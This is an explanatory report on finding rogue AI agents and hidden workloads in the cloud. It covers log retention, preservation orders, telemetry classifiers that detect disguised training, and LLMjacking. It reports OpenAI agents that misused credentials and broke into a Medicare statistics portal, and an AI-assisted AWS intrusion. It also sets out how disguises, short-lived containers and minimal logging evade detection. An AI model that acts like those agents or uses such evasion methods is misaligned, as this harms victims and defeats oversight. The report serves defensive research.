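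The investigation that solved the case began with another internal alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about unusual use of credentials in the research systems. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. While stopping the tests, OpenAI's staff found the Organization 1 account and preserved its files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in those files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after the attack, and that its own investigation had also found the hostname of an OpenAI software server and the same Organization 1 account.

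These matches differ in strength. Agents had picked up some Hugging Face credentials from public web pages, where unrelated thieves could also have found them, and OpenAI's report says only that the overlap in credentials makes a connection possible. Anyone who had found the leaked credential could also have used the Organization 1 account. The hostname is better evidence because it belonged to OpenAI's own server. All three are very unlikely to appear in two unrelated investigations.

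The match came 11 days after the agents first used the Modal container, a week after the last recovered action, and about a day after the alert. OpenAI's table of key events lists no complaint to Modal or reply from it, so these intervals don't measure how quickly an abuse desk responds. Much of the delay came before anyone compared evidence. If Hugging Face already had the hostname when OpenAI wrote on 17 July, asking OpenAI about it might have settled the matter three days sooner, but a company answering a customer's worried email has little reason to ask whether the customer was the attacker.

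## How long the records last

OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their evidence within two weeks of the intrusion, but many investigations start much later. A tenant can delete an instance minutes after an attack, and the provider may give its address to another customer within the hour. The logs linking the instance, address and account expire over the next few weeks or months. After that, the provider may be unable to identify the customer, even if an investigator supplies the right address and time.

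An investigator can complete the usual lookup from an attack to a customer only while the victim's server log and the provider's address assignments and control-plane entries for that time all still exist. If the provider deletes address assignments after 90 days, the lookup fails after that, even if the victim keeps its logs for two years.

### What the largest providers keep by default

AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a control-plane log that is on by default in every account and goes back 90 days. Google Cloud keeps its equivalent log, along with records of logins and system events, for 400 days. Most other Google Cloud logs expire after 30 days unless the customer chooses another period.

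| Type of log | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control plane | 90 days | 90 days | 400 days |
| Data access (who read or changed stored data) | Off; once on, the customer's choice of storage sets the period | Off; once on, the customer's choice of storage sets the period | Off for most services; 30 days once on |
| Network flow | Off; once on, the customer's choice of storage sets the period | Off; once on, the customer's choice of storage sets the period | Off; 30 days once on, and only a sample of the traffic |
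| Container output | Depends on the service; in AWS's own log store, no expiry unless the customer sets one | Depends on the service; usually 30 days once on | 30 days |

The AWS figure (90 days) and the Google figures (400 and 30 days) are current. The other entries come from the companies' 2025 documentation, and providers sometimes change these settings.

Customers can't tamper with the control-plane logs. AWS calls its event history immutable, and a customer's settings for other logs don't affect it. Google doesn't let customers delete its 400-day log or shorten its retention period. Customers do control how long other logs are kept. In an ordinary Google project, they can set the period anywhere from 1 day to 3,650 days, according to Google Cloud. A customer who wants to hide activity can choose one day, or never turn on the optional logs.

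Searching can also use up time. AWS's built-in search covers one account in one region and filters by one attribute at a time. Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* describes an AI-run intrusion that involved eight identities in four accounts over 16 days. Tracing it with the built-in search would have taken at least four searches, and more if the intruder had used several regions. Customers can avoid these repeated searches and the 90-day limit by sending copies of the events to their own storage. Additional copies can cost extra, according to AWS re:Post, the company's help site.

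Customers can see all of these logs. Providers also hold internal records of address assignments, which host ran which instance, and traffic through their own switches, but they publish little about how long they keep them. AWS may therefore still have relevant records after 90 days, but an outsider can only find out by asking. Billing records probably last longest, since tax and accounting rules commonly require companies to keep them for years.

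### What an ephemeral instance leaves behind

When a tenant deletes an ephemeral instance, its local disk and the contents of its memory are lost, including the running programs, open connections and any encryption keys in use. The history of which program started which is also lost, unless software on the machine had already sent it elsewhere. If the instance was an AI agent's sandbox, the lost data includes the agent's commands. Hugging Face had the agent's commands in July only because it had copied logs from the Modal container before they were lost.

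The provider still has the control-plane entries for the instance's creation and deletion, a billing line for the minutes used, and a reference to the image the instance started from. An investigator might learn from these records that 400 containers started from the same image within an hour, and that each ran for about four minutes. If the tenant has not deleted the image, a court could order the provider to produce it. The image may be of little use, because a container can start from a standard image and download its instructions afterwards.

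Some short-lived containers never appear in the provider's control-plane log. A tenant can rent twenty machines for a month and use Kubernetes to start thousands of brief containers on them. The provider logs only the twenty requests for machines. Kubernetes keeps its own record of events, but by default it deletes each entry after an hour. If one of the containers attacks someone, the provider can easily identify the tenant, because the machines and their addresses stay the same all month, but it can't tell which container was responsible or what was in it.

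A workload's short life hides what ran more than who paid for it. Knowing who paid may be enough if the provider only wants to suspend an account. But losing the record of what ran is serious when the provider has to work out whether the tenant was hijacked or which AI system was responsible.

### The Australian Medicare portal as an illustration

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, which administers Medicare, on 10 September,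 just under 83 days after the breach.

OpenAI identified itself as the operator, so nobody had to trace an address in this case. The table applies three retention periods to the real dates, but assumes that OpenAI had said nothing and that an investigator with only an unfamiliar address from the portal's log needed a cloud provider to identify the customer. It is an illustration, not evidence of which records OpenAI, its providers or Services Australia actually held.

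| Date in Australia | What had happened | Days since the breach | 30-day records | 90-day records | 400-day records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI had recorded the incident | 54 | Gone | 36 days left | 346 days left |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 | Gone | 7 days left | 317 days left |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability | 88 | Gone | 2 days left | 312 days left |
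| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator knew | 92 | Gone | Gone | 308 days left |

With Google's default retention periods, the flow records and the container's output would have expired on 19 July, before OpenAI noticed anything. On 10 September an investigator could still have used either AWS's 90-day log or Google's 400-day log to find out which account started the instance. But without flow records, the provider could not have confirmed that this machine had contacted the portal, and would have had to trust the timestamp in the victim's log. A week later the AWS log would also have expired, leaving only billing lines and whatever AWS keeps internally.

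The records kept for 90 days would have expired while officials were still passing the news along. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tips from the public, and then a weekend caused further delay. Such delays are ordinary, and a margin of seven days left little room for them.

Longer retention would not have revealed the breach either. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. If the review finds another victim from that month, any 90-day records will have expired around February 2026, and any 400-day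 records will start to expire in early December 2026.

Another remedy is to shorten the delay. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report, says the Australian government has accepted a recommendation to make AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their models immediately. The government plans to legislate in 2027. Such a duty would have saved at least 29 of the 83 days, but it would not have shortened the six weeks before August, when OpenAI didn't know there was anything to report.

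### Asking a provider to keep records

An investigator who can't yet get a court order can try to stop the records from expiring. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets a government body require a provider to keep the records it already has for another 90 days while the government seeks the legal authority to see them. The request can be renewed for 90 more days, and no judge has to approve it. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its member countries to adopt similar powers, which they can use on one another's behalf. An EU regulation on electronic evidence, due to apply from August 2026, creates preservation orders that last 60 days and can be extended by 30.

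These powers cover only records that still exist when the request arrives. A request on 10 September for the records of the Medicare portal's hypothetical attacker would have saved the 90-day records, but one sent on 19 September would have saved only the 400-day ones. An investigator therefore does better to send the request before identifying the account, by naming an address and a few hours on one date. A private company that is attacked can't issue such a demand itself. It can ask the provider to keep the records voluntarily, or persuade the police to act, which takes time.

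A preservation request also doesn't oblige the provider to start recording anything new. It is poorly suited to a machine that is still running, because someone has to capture the machine before the tenant deletes it.

The main legal objection, argued by the American law professor Orin Kerr, is that copying the contents of somebody's account at the government's request is itself a seizure under the US Constitution, and that the government should need a reason for it. The objection is much weaker against preserving a list of who held an address, because the list contains none of the customer's files or messages.

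### Rules that set a minimum

After Russian intruders used software from the company SolarWinds to get into US government networks, the White House told federal agencies to keep far more records. *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), a memorandum known as M-21-31, required agencies to keep logs for 12 months in active storage and a further 18 months in cheaper cold storage. These periods applied to AWS and Azure logs, but the active period for Google Cloud logs was six months. The required logs included network flows, billing data and the tables that translate internal addresses into public ones. Agencies had to keep full recordings of network traffic, which are very large, for only 72 hours.

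The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for the top level of event logging, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). On 22 May 2026, the White House rescinded the memorandum that set the requirement. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) says that most agencies had found it neither feasible nor cost-effective to keep vast quantities of data without a clear use.

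Under the new minimum, logs must be immediately searchable for six months and retrievable after some preparation for a year. The memorandum is not quite consistent about this, because its own scale of progress requires six months of searchable logs only at the highest level, and agencies have to reach only the level below, which requires three months. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, dates the accompanying technical guidance to 20 August, which puts the deadline for reaching that lower level in early July 2027.

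Both memoranda govern the agencies' own systems, including those that contractors run for them. They lengthen *V* but do not change *A* or *C*. An American agency in Services Australia's position should still have had the attacker's address after 83 days, but neither memorandum would have required a cloud provider to keep a record of who had used that address.

India went further in 2022, when its national computer emergency response team directed cloud providers, among others, to keep customers' validated names, rental dates and assigned IP addresses for five years after the customer leaves. Abuse desks need these records. The same directions covered companies that sell virtual private networks, which hide a user's IP address, and several of them removed their servers from India. A customer who wants to stay anonymous can likewise rent servers in another country. China's Cybersecurity Law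 requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

#### Cost and privacy

The complaint about cost is stronger for flow records than for records of address assignments. If a provider makes a million address assignments a day and each takes 200 bytes to record, a year of them comes to about 73 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Flow records can take up thousands of times more space, because one machine may open thousands of connections while it holds a single address. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* describes a similar view in the US guidance: agencies should decide which logs must be searchable immediately and move the rest to cheaper storage. The guidance also warns that summarizing logs to save money can leave them useless in an investigation.

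Reading old records also costs money. According to Information Age, OpenAI's review of its agents' past behaviour involved about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than US$500,000 a day.

Critics object on privacy grounds that keeping records of whom everyone contacts exposes many innocent people to thieves, dishonest employees and intrusive governments for the sake of a few investigations. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that had made telecoms companies keep such data for six months to two years. But in 2020 the court accepted that governments could require companies to keep the IP addresses assigned to all internet users, for a limited time and for serious purposes, partly because an address alone reveals less than a list of the people someone has contacted.

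A provider could apply the same distinction by keeping address assignments for a year or more and deleting flow records after a few weeks. That would address most of the cost objection and some of the privacy objection. However, if a complaint arrived after the flow records were deleted, the provider could still name a customer but couldn't check the name against the traffic. A wrong time zone in the victim's log would again be enough to make the provider suspend the wrong customer.

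## Recognising AI training and other workloads from telemetry

Account and address records can lead a provider to a customer, but they don't show what the customer's machines are computing. A provider may need to know this while the machines are still running. For example, one account may have forty workloads, only one of them dangerous, or an informant may report a forbidden training run without giving an address to trace. Providers do not normally read customers' code or data, so they have to infer the kind of computation from telemetry.

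### Why training leaves a different trace

To run a finished model, which is called inference, an accelerator performs a *forward pass*. It takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and calculates a prediction using the model's weights. Training adds two steps. In the *backward pass*, the accelerator works out how each weight should change to reduce the error in the prediction, and in the *optimiser update* it changes the weights. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. A customer can spread this energy use over a longer period but cannot avoid it.

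Power draw dips briefly during each optimiser update, because the accelerator spends most of that time moving numbers in and out of memory. Training also needs more memory than running the same model, because the accelerator must keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them.

When many accelerators train one model together, they must combine their corrections to the weights. A model with 70 billion weights has 70 billion corrections, or 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while a page of generated text is a few kilobytes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using this difference to prevent large training runs. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but an outside connection with only enough bandwidth for text.

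A single measurement often isn't enough to separate training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations that involved no training. In 101 of them (35%), the number of calculations the chip made per byte fetched from memory fell within the range for training. A model processing a long prompt handles many tokens at once, as it does in training, and only the pattern over time shows that no backward pass follows, as it would in training.

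### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours, on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. They read nine counters once a second, all built into every recent NVIDIA GPU: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Reading the counters does not measurably slow the workload.

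Of the runs, 867 were training, and 421 of those were disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and the other 185 were either work such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining, or idle GPUs. The researchers divided the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as how regularly the power draw repeated and how fast the memory filled. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, and tested it on runs it had not been trained on.

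The classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Its accuracy was almost the same with windows of only five seconds. The 98.2% is less impressive than it sounds because training made up 62% of the runs, so labelling every window as training would have been about 62% accurate. It is still higher than the 95% that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites for earlier classifiers.

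A provider would not need training examples from every type of chip. The classifier was more than 99% accurate each time it was trained on eight of the nine GPU models and tested on the other. But a classifier trained on only one consumer GPU was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips.

The researchers tested disguises in five rounds, inventing new ones to defeat the current classifier and then retraining it. A classifier trained only on ordinary work detected anywhere from none to all of the disguised runs, depending on the disguise. After training on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. For a more realistic test, using disguises the provider had not seen before, the researchers left each of their 20 families of disguise out of the training data in turn. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but detection fell below 90% for five families. Detection was lowest, at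 42.6%, for a family they had designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier.

Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, even under unfamiliar disguises. The researchers attribute this partly to traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. NVLink traffic isn't one of the nine counters, so the classifier can only have picked it up through side effects such as changes in power draw.

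The tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine and trained models with at most 70 billion weights, so they are indirect evidence about training runs on thousands of chips. They also left out services that answer many users at once. Cloud providers probably host many of these, and nobody knows how often the classifier would mistake them for training.

### Whether the provider can read the counters

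Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. That is true of serverless containers, and of clusters where the provider runs the operating system, but not of virtual machines or bare metal.

Providers commonly rent out whole GPUs by *pass-through*, in which the hypervisor hands a chip directly to one customer's virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPU Performance* explains that the hypervisor then cannot monitor the chip's performance. NVIDIA's monitoring program, run on the host, does not list the chip, and only the customer's virtual machine can read the counters. If several virtual machines share a GPU through NVIDIA's software, the host can read each one's GPU usage every second and the names of its programs. The provider therefore gets less detail about customers who rent whole GPUs, including anyone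 training a large model, than about those who rent part of one.

This documentation covers the hypervisors that NVIDIA supports, and a large cloud company with its own hypervisor may read the counters another way. But the standard way is through NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the customer's virtual machine.

Bare metal has the same problem. Lenovo's *Management options*, a guide to a rack of NVIDIA GB300 chips, lists the monitoring program as an in-band tool, meaning that it runs in the machine's operating system, which the customer controls. The provider still has out-of-band access through the server's management controller, a small separate computer that keeps working whatever the customer installs. For the DGX B300 server, NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists power, temperature and cooling sensors, health logs, and controls for limiting power or switching the machine off. It does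 not list GPU utilisation, memory in use or clock speeds. The controller may provide more data than this, but NVIDIA's out-of-band specification and catalogue of data-centre telemetry are on NVOnline, its portal for partners, and *Collateral References* gives only their document numbers.

| What the customer rents | Can the provider read the nine counters? | What it can measure without the customer's software |
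|---|---|---|
| Container on a machine the provider runs | Yes, through its own operating system | All nine, plus network traffic |
| Part of a GPU, through NVIDIA's sharing software | Mostly: use per virtual machine and per program | Those readings, plus power and network traffic |
| Whole GPU, passed through to a virtual machine | Only from inside the customer's machine | Power, temperature, network traffic |
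| Bare metal | Only from inside the customer's machine | Power, temperature, network traffic |

If the provider relies on monitoring software inside the customer's machine, a dishonest customer could send false readings or replay old ones from a harmless job. Rahman and Tajdari say that to prevent this, the hardware would have to protect the counters, sign the readings and check that nobody had replaced the monitoring software.

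*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tests another approach, giving the GPU tasks and measuring how it performs them. Three of the tests noticeably increased power use. Another used almost no extra power but had to occupy a large block of the GPU's memory, which left less for the customer's model. A provider might accept these drawbacks in an investigation but would find it hard to impose them on every customer all the time.

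### Measuring the current from outside

The provider can still measure power without the customer's help. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 data-centre GPU and sampled the current 10 million times a second.

The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle chip. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not trained on. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its answers that are right, was 0.955 out of 1. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies, so a cheaper probe might be enough. Accuracy was still 94.6% when the sampling rate was cut to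 about 38,000 samples a second. An ordinary server power sensor probably samples far more slowly.

Gargiulo and Kulp added 680 recordings of training that they had disguised as inference in four ways. The table gives the range of detection rates across all the disguises in each study. The ranges are only roughly comparable, because the two studies used different disguises and calculated their ranges differently.

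| What the researchers trained the classifier on | Nine counters | Current probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work only | 0–100% | 30–100% |
| Ordinary work and other disguises | 43–100% | 48–100% |
| Ordinary work and the same disguise | 100% | 86–100%, on unfamiliar models |

Almost all the misses in the probe's second row came from one disguise. The researchers added a rule that looks for the brief dip in current during an optimiser update, which raised detection of that disguise to at least 98%. They designed the rule after seeing this disguise, so the figure does not show how well it would detect a new one. The rule also produced some extra false alarms on recordings they had not used to set its threshold.

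The disguises cut training speed by 28.1% to 69.3% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures. A 30-day job would take 42 to 98 days. Customers who pay by the hour would pay for the extra time, but an operator using somebody else's account would not.

All the recordings came from one chip, and the inference runs only processed prompts, without generating answers. When a model generates an answer, the accelerator spends much of its time fetching data from memory, as it does during an optimiser update. Ordinary chat services might therefore set off more false alarms than these recordings suggest.

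Measuring the whole computer's power draw may also reveal work that the GPU counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared its total power draw with the GPU's reported draw. The difference was 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts for several of the disguises, because they kept the main processor busy.

#### How much work a power meter can miss

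Identifying a chip's main workload is easier than ruling out additional hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared computation could go unnoticed if an inspector knew only the total energy used. On NVIDIA's A100, an older data-centre chip, the energy for one operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because of the number format. The same total could therefore come from a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

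Suppose the customer's declared work takes up a fraction *h* of the machine's capacity, and the inspector has confirmed its number format. With the measured values, the hidden work, as a fraction of the same capacity, cannot exceed

β(*h*) = min[2.14*h* + 0.26, 2(1 − *h*)].

The first expression is the limit set by energy, which rises with *h* because the inspector is uncertain about the energy use of every declared operation. The second is the limit set by machine time, which falls as declared work fills the machine. The two are equal at *h* = 0.42, where β is 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the formula allows hidden work to use a number format that runs twice as fast.

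This is an upper limit that a real machine may not be able to reach. A schedule the researchers constructed hid at least 0.41. If the inspector could also rerun the declared work and impose every other restriction they considered, the limit fell to 0.059. Kimpson and colleagues used only total energy, so a probe as fast as Gargiulo and Kulp's might do better, but neither group tested that.

### How many alarms would be right

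Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when a provider checks thousands of workloads. Suppose a provider has 10,000 workloads, of which 10 are hidden training runs and the rest are not training. If it classifies each workload once at Rahman and Tajdari's rates, it finds 98.9% of the hidden runs, or about 10. It also wrongly flags 3.06% of the other 9,990, or about 306, so only about 3% of its 316 flags are correct.

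| Change to the example | Hidden runs found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| All the hidden runs use the hardest disguise (42.6% detected) | 4 | 306 | 1% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% and detection stays the same | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| The provider checks only the 200 largest workloads, which include all 10 hidden runs | 10 | 6 | 63% |

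Billing records already show which workloads are largest, so narrowing the search to them takes almost no extra work. In this example, narrowing the search helps more than cutting the classifier's false alarm rate by a factor of 30. It fails if the hidden runs are small, or if an operator has split one large run between providers.

The example also understates the provider's difficulty, because many cloud customers train models openly and lawfully, and even a perfect classifier would flag all of them. To find the hidden runs, the provider would need to know which customers had disclosed that they were training, and customers often have no duty to disclose it.

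Rahman and Tajdari's rates are for 30-second windows, not whole workloads. An hour contains 120 windows, so if false alarms occurred at random, the chance of at least one in an hour of non-training work would be 1 − 0.9694¹²⁰, or about 98%. A provider could remove most random errors by flagging only workloads that look like training in most of their windows. But the errors probably cluster in workloads that closely resemble training, and watching those workloads for longer would not correct the errors. The true number of false alarms could therefore be well above or below 306.

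A flag that is right 3% of the time may justify asking the customer what it is running or checking its other records, but it is a poor reason to cut the customer off.

### From a kind of workload to a particular system

Even a perfect training detector could miss the AI system that has to be stopped. An agent attacking other computers is usually a trained model running inference, so the detector would classify it the same way as a chatbot.

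These classifiers are also poorly suited to telling one model from another. Their designers wanted them to work on any model, so the classifiers ignore information that a provider would want when looking for a particular one. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier ignores absolute levels of power and memory use, which vary from model to model, when it separates training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp's ignores the overall strength of the signal.

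Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to tell models apart in *Wave*, using 24 detailed performance counters to identify types of inference. Rahman and Tajdari report that the method is 87% to 93% accurate but adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. The paper's accompanying code (sept-usc's *Wave*) requires NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, a tool for debugging GPU programs. A provider could not quietly run it on a GPU that it had passed through to a customer.

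In a master's thesis, Motta (2026) identified models from the way programs compete for parts of the same GPU. The F1 score was 0.96 for models with distinct designs but only 0.63 for those with similar structures. A dangerous system may be a retrained copy of a public model, with the same structure but different weights. Performance counters might show which public model it came from, but would be unlikely to distinguish it from harmless copies.

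More detailed telemetry also reveals more about customers' data. Some models contain many specialised parts, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *RouteScan* (2026) used a debugging tool to measure how much work each expert did, and separated harmful prompts from similarly worded harmless ones with an F1 score of 0.892. A second analysis of the same data showed substantial overlap between the two groups. If this approach improves, a provider could learn something about customers' prompts without reading them, so a promise not to read content would protect customers less than they expect.

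#### Matching files

A provider could look for a known file by comparing *hashes*, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one byte produces a different one. If a developer supplies the hash of its model's weights or of the disk image the system starts from, the provider can search the files it stores for a match, if its contracts allow it. A match is strong evidence that a customer has the file, but not that the customer is running it. The lack of a match is only weak evidence that the customer doesn't have the model, because the file may have been altered or encrypted. Encrypted memory would also prevent the provider from checking the weights while the model runs.

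*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the original data and use the hashes to check that nobody had altered it. This would help to audit an operator who has to answer such demands, but a provider could not use hashes of encrypted traffic to identify which model had arrived.

#### Matching scale and timing

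If a victim can say exactly when an agent acted, the provider can check which workloads were busy just before each action. Suppose each unrelated workload is busy 10% of the time, at random. The chance that a given one was busy before all of five actions is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Among 10,000 such workloads, the provider would expect 0.1 false matches, so a single match would be a strong lead. Knowing roughly how many accelerators the agent's system needs would narrow the search further.

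Real workloads are harder to match by timing because many are busy at the same hours of the day, which makes coincidences more common. A server that answers thousands of users is busy all the time, so its timing shows nothing about any one agent. The comparison also needs accurate clocks and telemetry that the provider has not yet deleted.

#### Getting the developer's help

A developer whose weights have been stolen may not know which accounts the thief is using, but it can run the same model on the same type of accelerator and give the provider a recording of the telemetry for comparison. *ShadowScope* (2025) similarly detects interference with a GPU program by comparing the program's behaviour with a trusted reference run. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to classify chip activity from measurements such as power if a government was trying to deceive inspectors.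 They considered it more feasible if the inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would let them collect correctly labelled examples of the work they were looking for.

Checking whether one known program is running normally is much easier than finding it among thousands of unknown ones. A thief may run the model with different software or on different chips, which would make the reference recording a poor match. The base-rate problem also applies here. If a comparison wrongly matched 1% of 10,000 workloads, the provider would have to rule out about 100 innocent customers before acting on the right one.

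## What the hunt for hijacked cloud accounts shows

Researchers tested these classifiers on workloads they had started themselves. Providers and their customers have more practice finding workloads that thieves start in an honest customer's account. *Cryptojacking* is mining cryptocurrency on a victim's machines, and *LLMjacking* is running large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, at a victim's expense.

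Criminals once used hijacked cloud machines mainly to mine cryptocurrency. A Google study cited by SC Media found mining on 86% of compromised instances. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, Google now expects criminals to turn to LLMjacking, the theft of access to AI models, because they can resell that access quickly while the victim pays.

### Finding a miner

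Everyone who mines a given currency has to perform the same calculation repeatedly. A single machine rarely wins a reward, so most miners join a *pool*, a server that hands out pieces of the work and divides the proceeds. The mining program has to keep contacting the pool. A provider can therefore look for miners by comparing its flow records with a list of known pool addresses, although a thief can avoid this check by connecting through a relay.

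A provider can also look for the mining program itself. Google Cloud's Virtual Machine Threat Detection is built into the hypervisor and reads an instance's memory from outside. The customer doesn't have to install anything, and the instance keeps running during the scan. A scan for miners works roughly as follows.

1. The scanner collects the names of the running programs, the processor time each one uses, readings from the processor's performance counters, and hashes of pages of memory.
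2. It compares the hashes with those of known mining programs.
3. It searches the memory for patterns typical of mining, such as the constants used in the calculation. A thief who modifies a mining program can change its hashes, but the program will usually still need the constants.
4. If it finds a match, it tries to identify the process responsible and reports it to the customer as a high-severity threat.

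Google scans each instance's memory immediately after creation and every 30 minutes after that. If a thief installs a miner ten minutes after an instance starts and deletes the instance 15 minutes later, no scan will take place while the miner is running. A separate scan looks for known malware on a copy of the instance's disk, but it may run only once a day.

The memory scanner can't read instances that use confidential computing, because their memory is encrypted. It also doesn't support Arm processors and has limited ability to find Windows miners. The disk scanner can't read disks encrypted with keys that the customer supplies or manages. Google's description covers the instance's memory and processor but not the accelerator's own memory, where a model's weights are normally held while the model runs.

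Google turns the scans on automatically for organisations with its premium security service, which can turn them off. The scans protect customers against intruders, so an operator that controls its own account has no reason to use them. The scans also require a hypervisor that can read an instance's memory, which AWS rules out on Nitro.

### Finding a stolen model call

LLMjacking often leaves no suspicious program to find. The thief uses a valid key to send requests to a model the provider already hosts. According to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), the provider treats these requests as normal use and bills the customer. Investigators therefore have to look for changes in account activity, most of which could also be innocent.

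| Change in the account | Where it appears | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Spending or model calls rise sharply | Billing and usage records | The customer has launched a product |
| Someone turns on an AI service that the account has never used | Control-plane log | A new project |
| Someone requests a higher quota, the provider's cap on what an account can use | Control-plane log | The business is growing |
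| Someone requests GPUs, or machines in an unfamiliar region | Control-plane log | A new training job or market |
| Someone creates keys or users | Control-plane log | A new employee |
| A key is in use from a new address or program | Log of requests to the service | Remote work or a software update |

A billing alarm compares an account's recent use with its normal use. Suppose a company makes 20,000 model calls a day and asks for an alert when a day's total reaches 40,000. A thief who makes 100 calls a day raises the total by 0.5%, which is too little to trigger the alert. One who makes 27,000 calls an hour adds 20,000 calls in about 45 minutes. Usage data can take hours to reach the billing system, so the alert may arrive later than that, and someone then has to read it.

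Changes recorded in the control-plane log can give an earlier warning. Mandiant, Google's security business, investigated several incidents in which intruders used stolen keys to turn on victims' AI services that were off when they arrived. A provider or customer could treat that change as an alarm before the first expensive call. In another case, an intruder created a backdoor account and disguised it as an internal tool for reducing bills.

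ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* describes a case from a Google report of September 2026 in which one intruder left nearly all of these signs. The intruder used an exposed developer token to enter an organisation's Google Cloud account, turned on a Gemini service, put AI software in containers that anyone on the internet could reach, and created a new account with editing rights. The intruder then applied for a larger GPU quota and started several machines with 48 virtual processors each, and the victim paid for the complete AI system.

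### Eight minutes to full control

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack on an AWS account that the security firm Sysdig observed on 28 November 2025. The intruder found working credentials in storage that the victim had left open to the public. Within eight minutes, the intruder had replaced the code of an existing function in the account and used it to create a key for an administrator. The intruder also tried to enter accounts with made-up numbers such as 123456789012, which is one reason Brucato and Clark think the intruder used an AI model throughout.

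The intruder then used 19 identities (14 sessions under six roles, plus five user accounts) and changed its IP address with every request. An investigator who began with one credential or address would have seen only a small part of the activity. The intruder checked whether the account was recording prompts and answers, found that it wasn't, and then called nine models.

It also tried five times to start one of AWS's most powerful GPU machines, but AWS had none free. It then started an older type that costs $32.77 an hour and shut it down after five minutes. Brucato and Clark could not determine why. Those five minutes would have cost less than $3, so a billing alarm would have been useless. The control-plane log, however, would have shown five failed requests for a very expensive machine.

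The intruder had also stored a script in the account. It would have started another GPU machine with an open web page for controlling it, so the intruder could have returned to the machine even after the victim revoked every stolen key.

### Time to damage and time to detection

*The Rise of LLMJacking*, which Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote with Mandiant and published on 2 November 2026, is the most detailed account of how costly this theft has become. In one case, according to Help Net Security, an intruder made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google as saying that fraudulent charges to individual victims exceeded $100,000 in a day and, for some, reached a total of $1 million before access was revoked.

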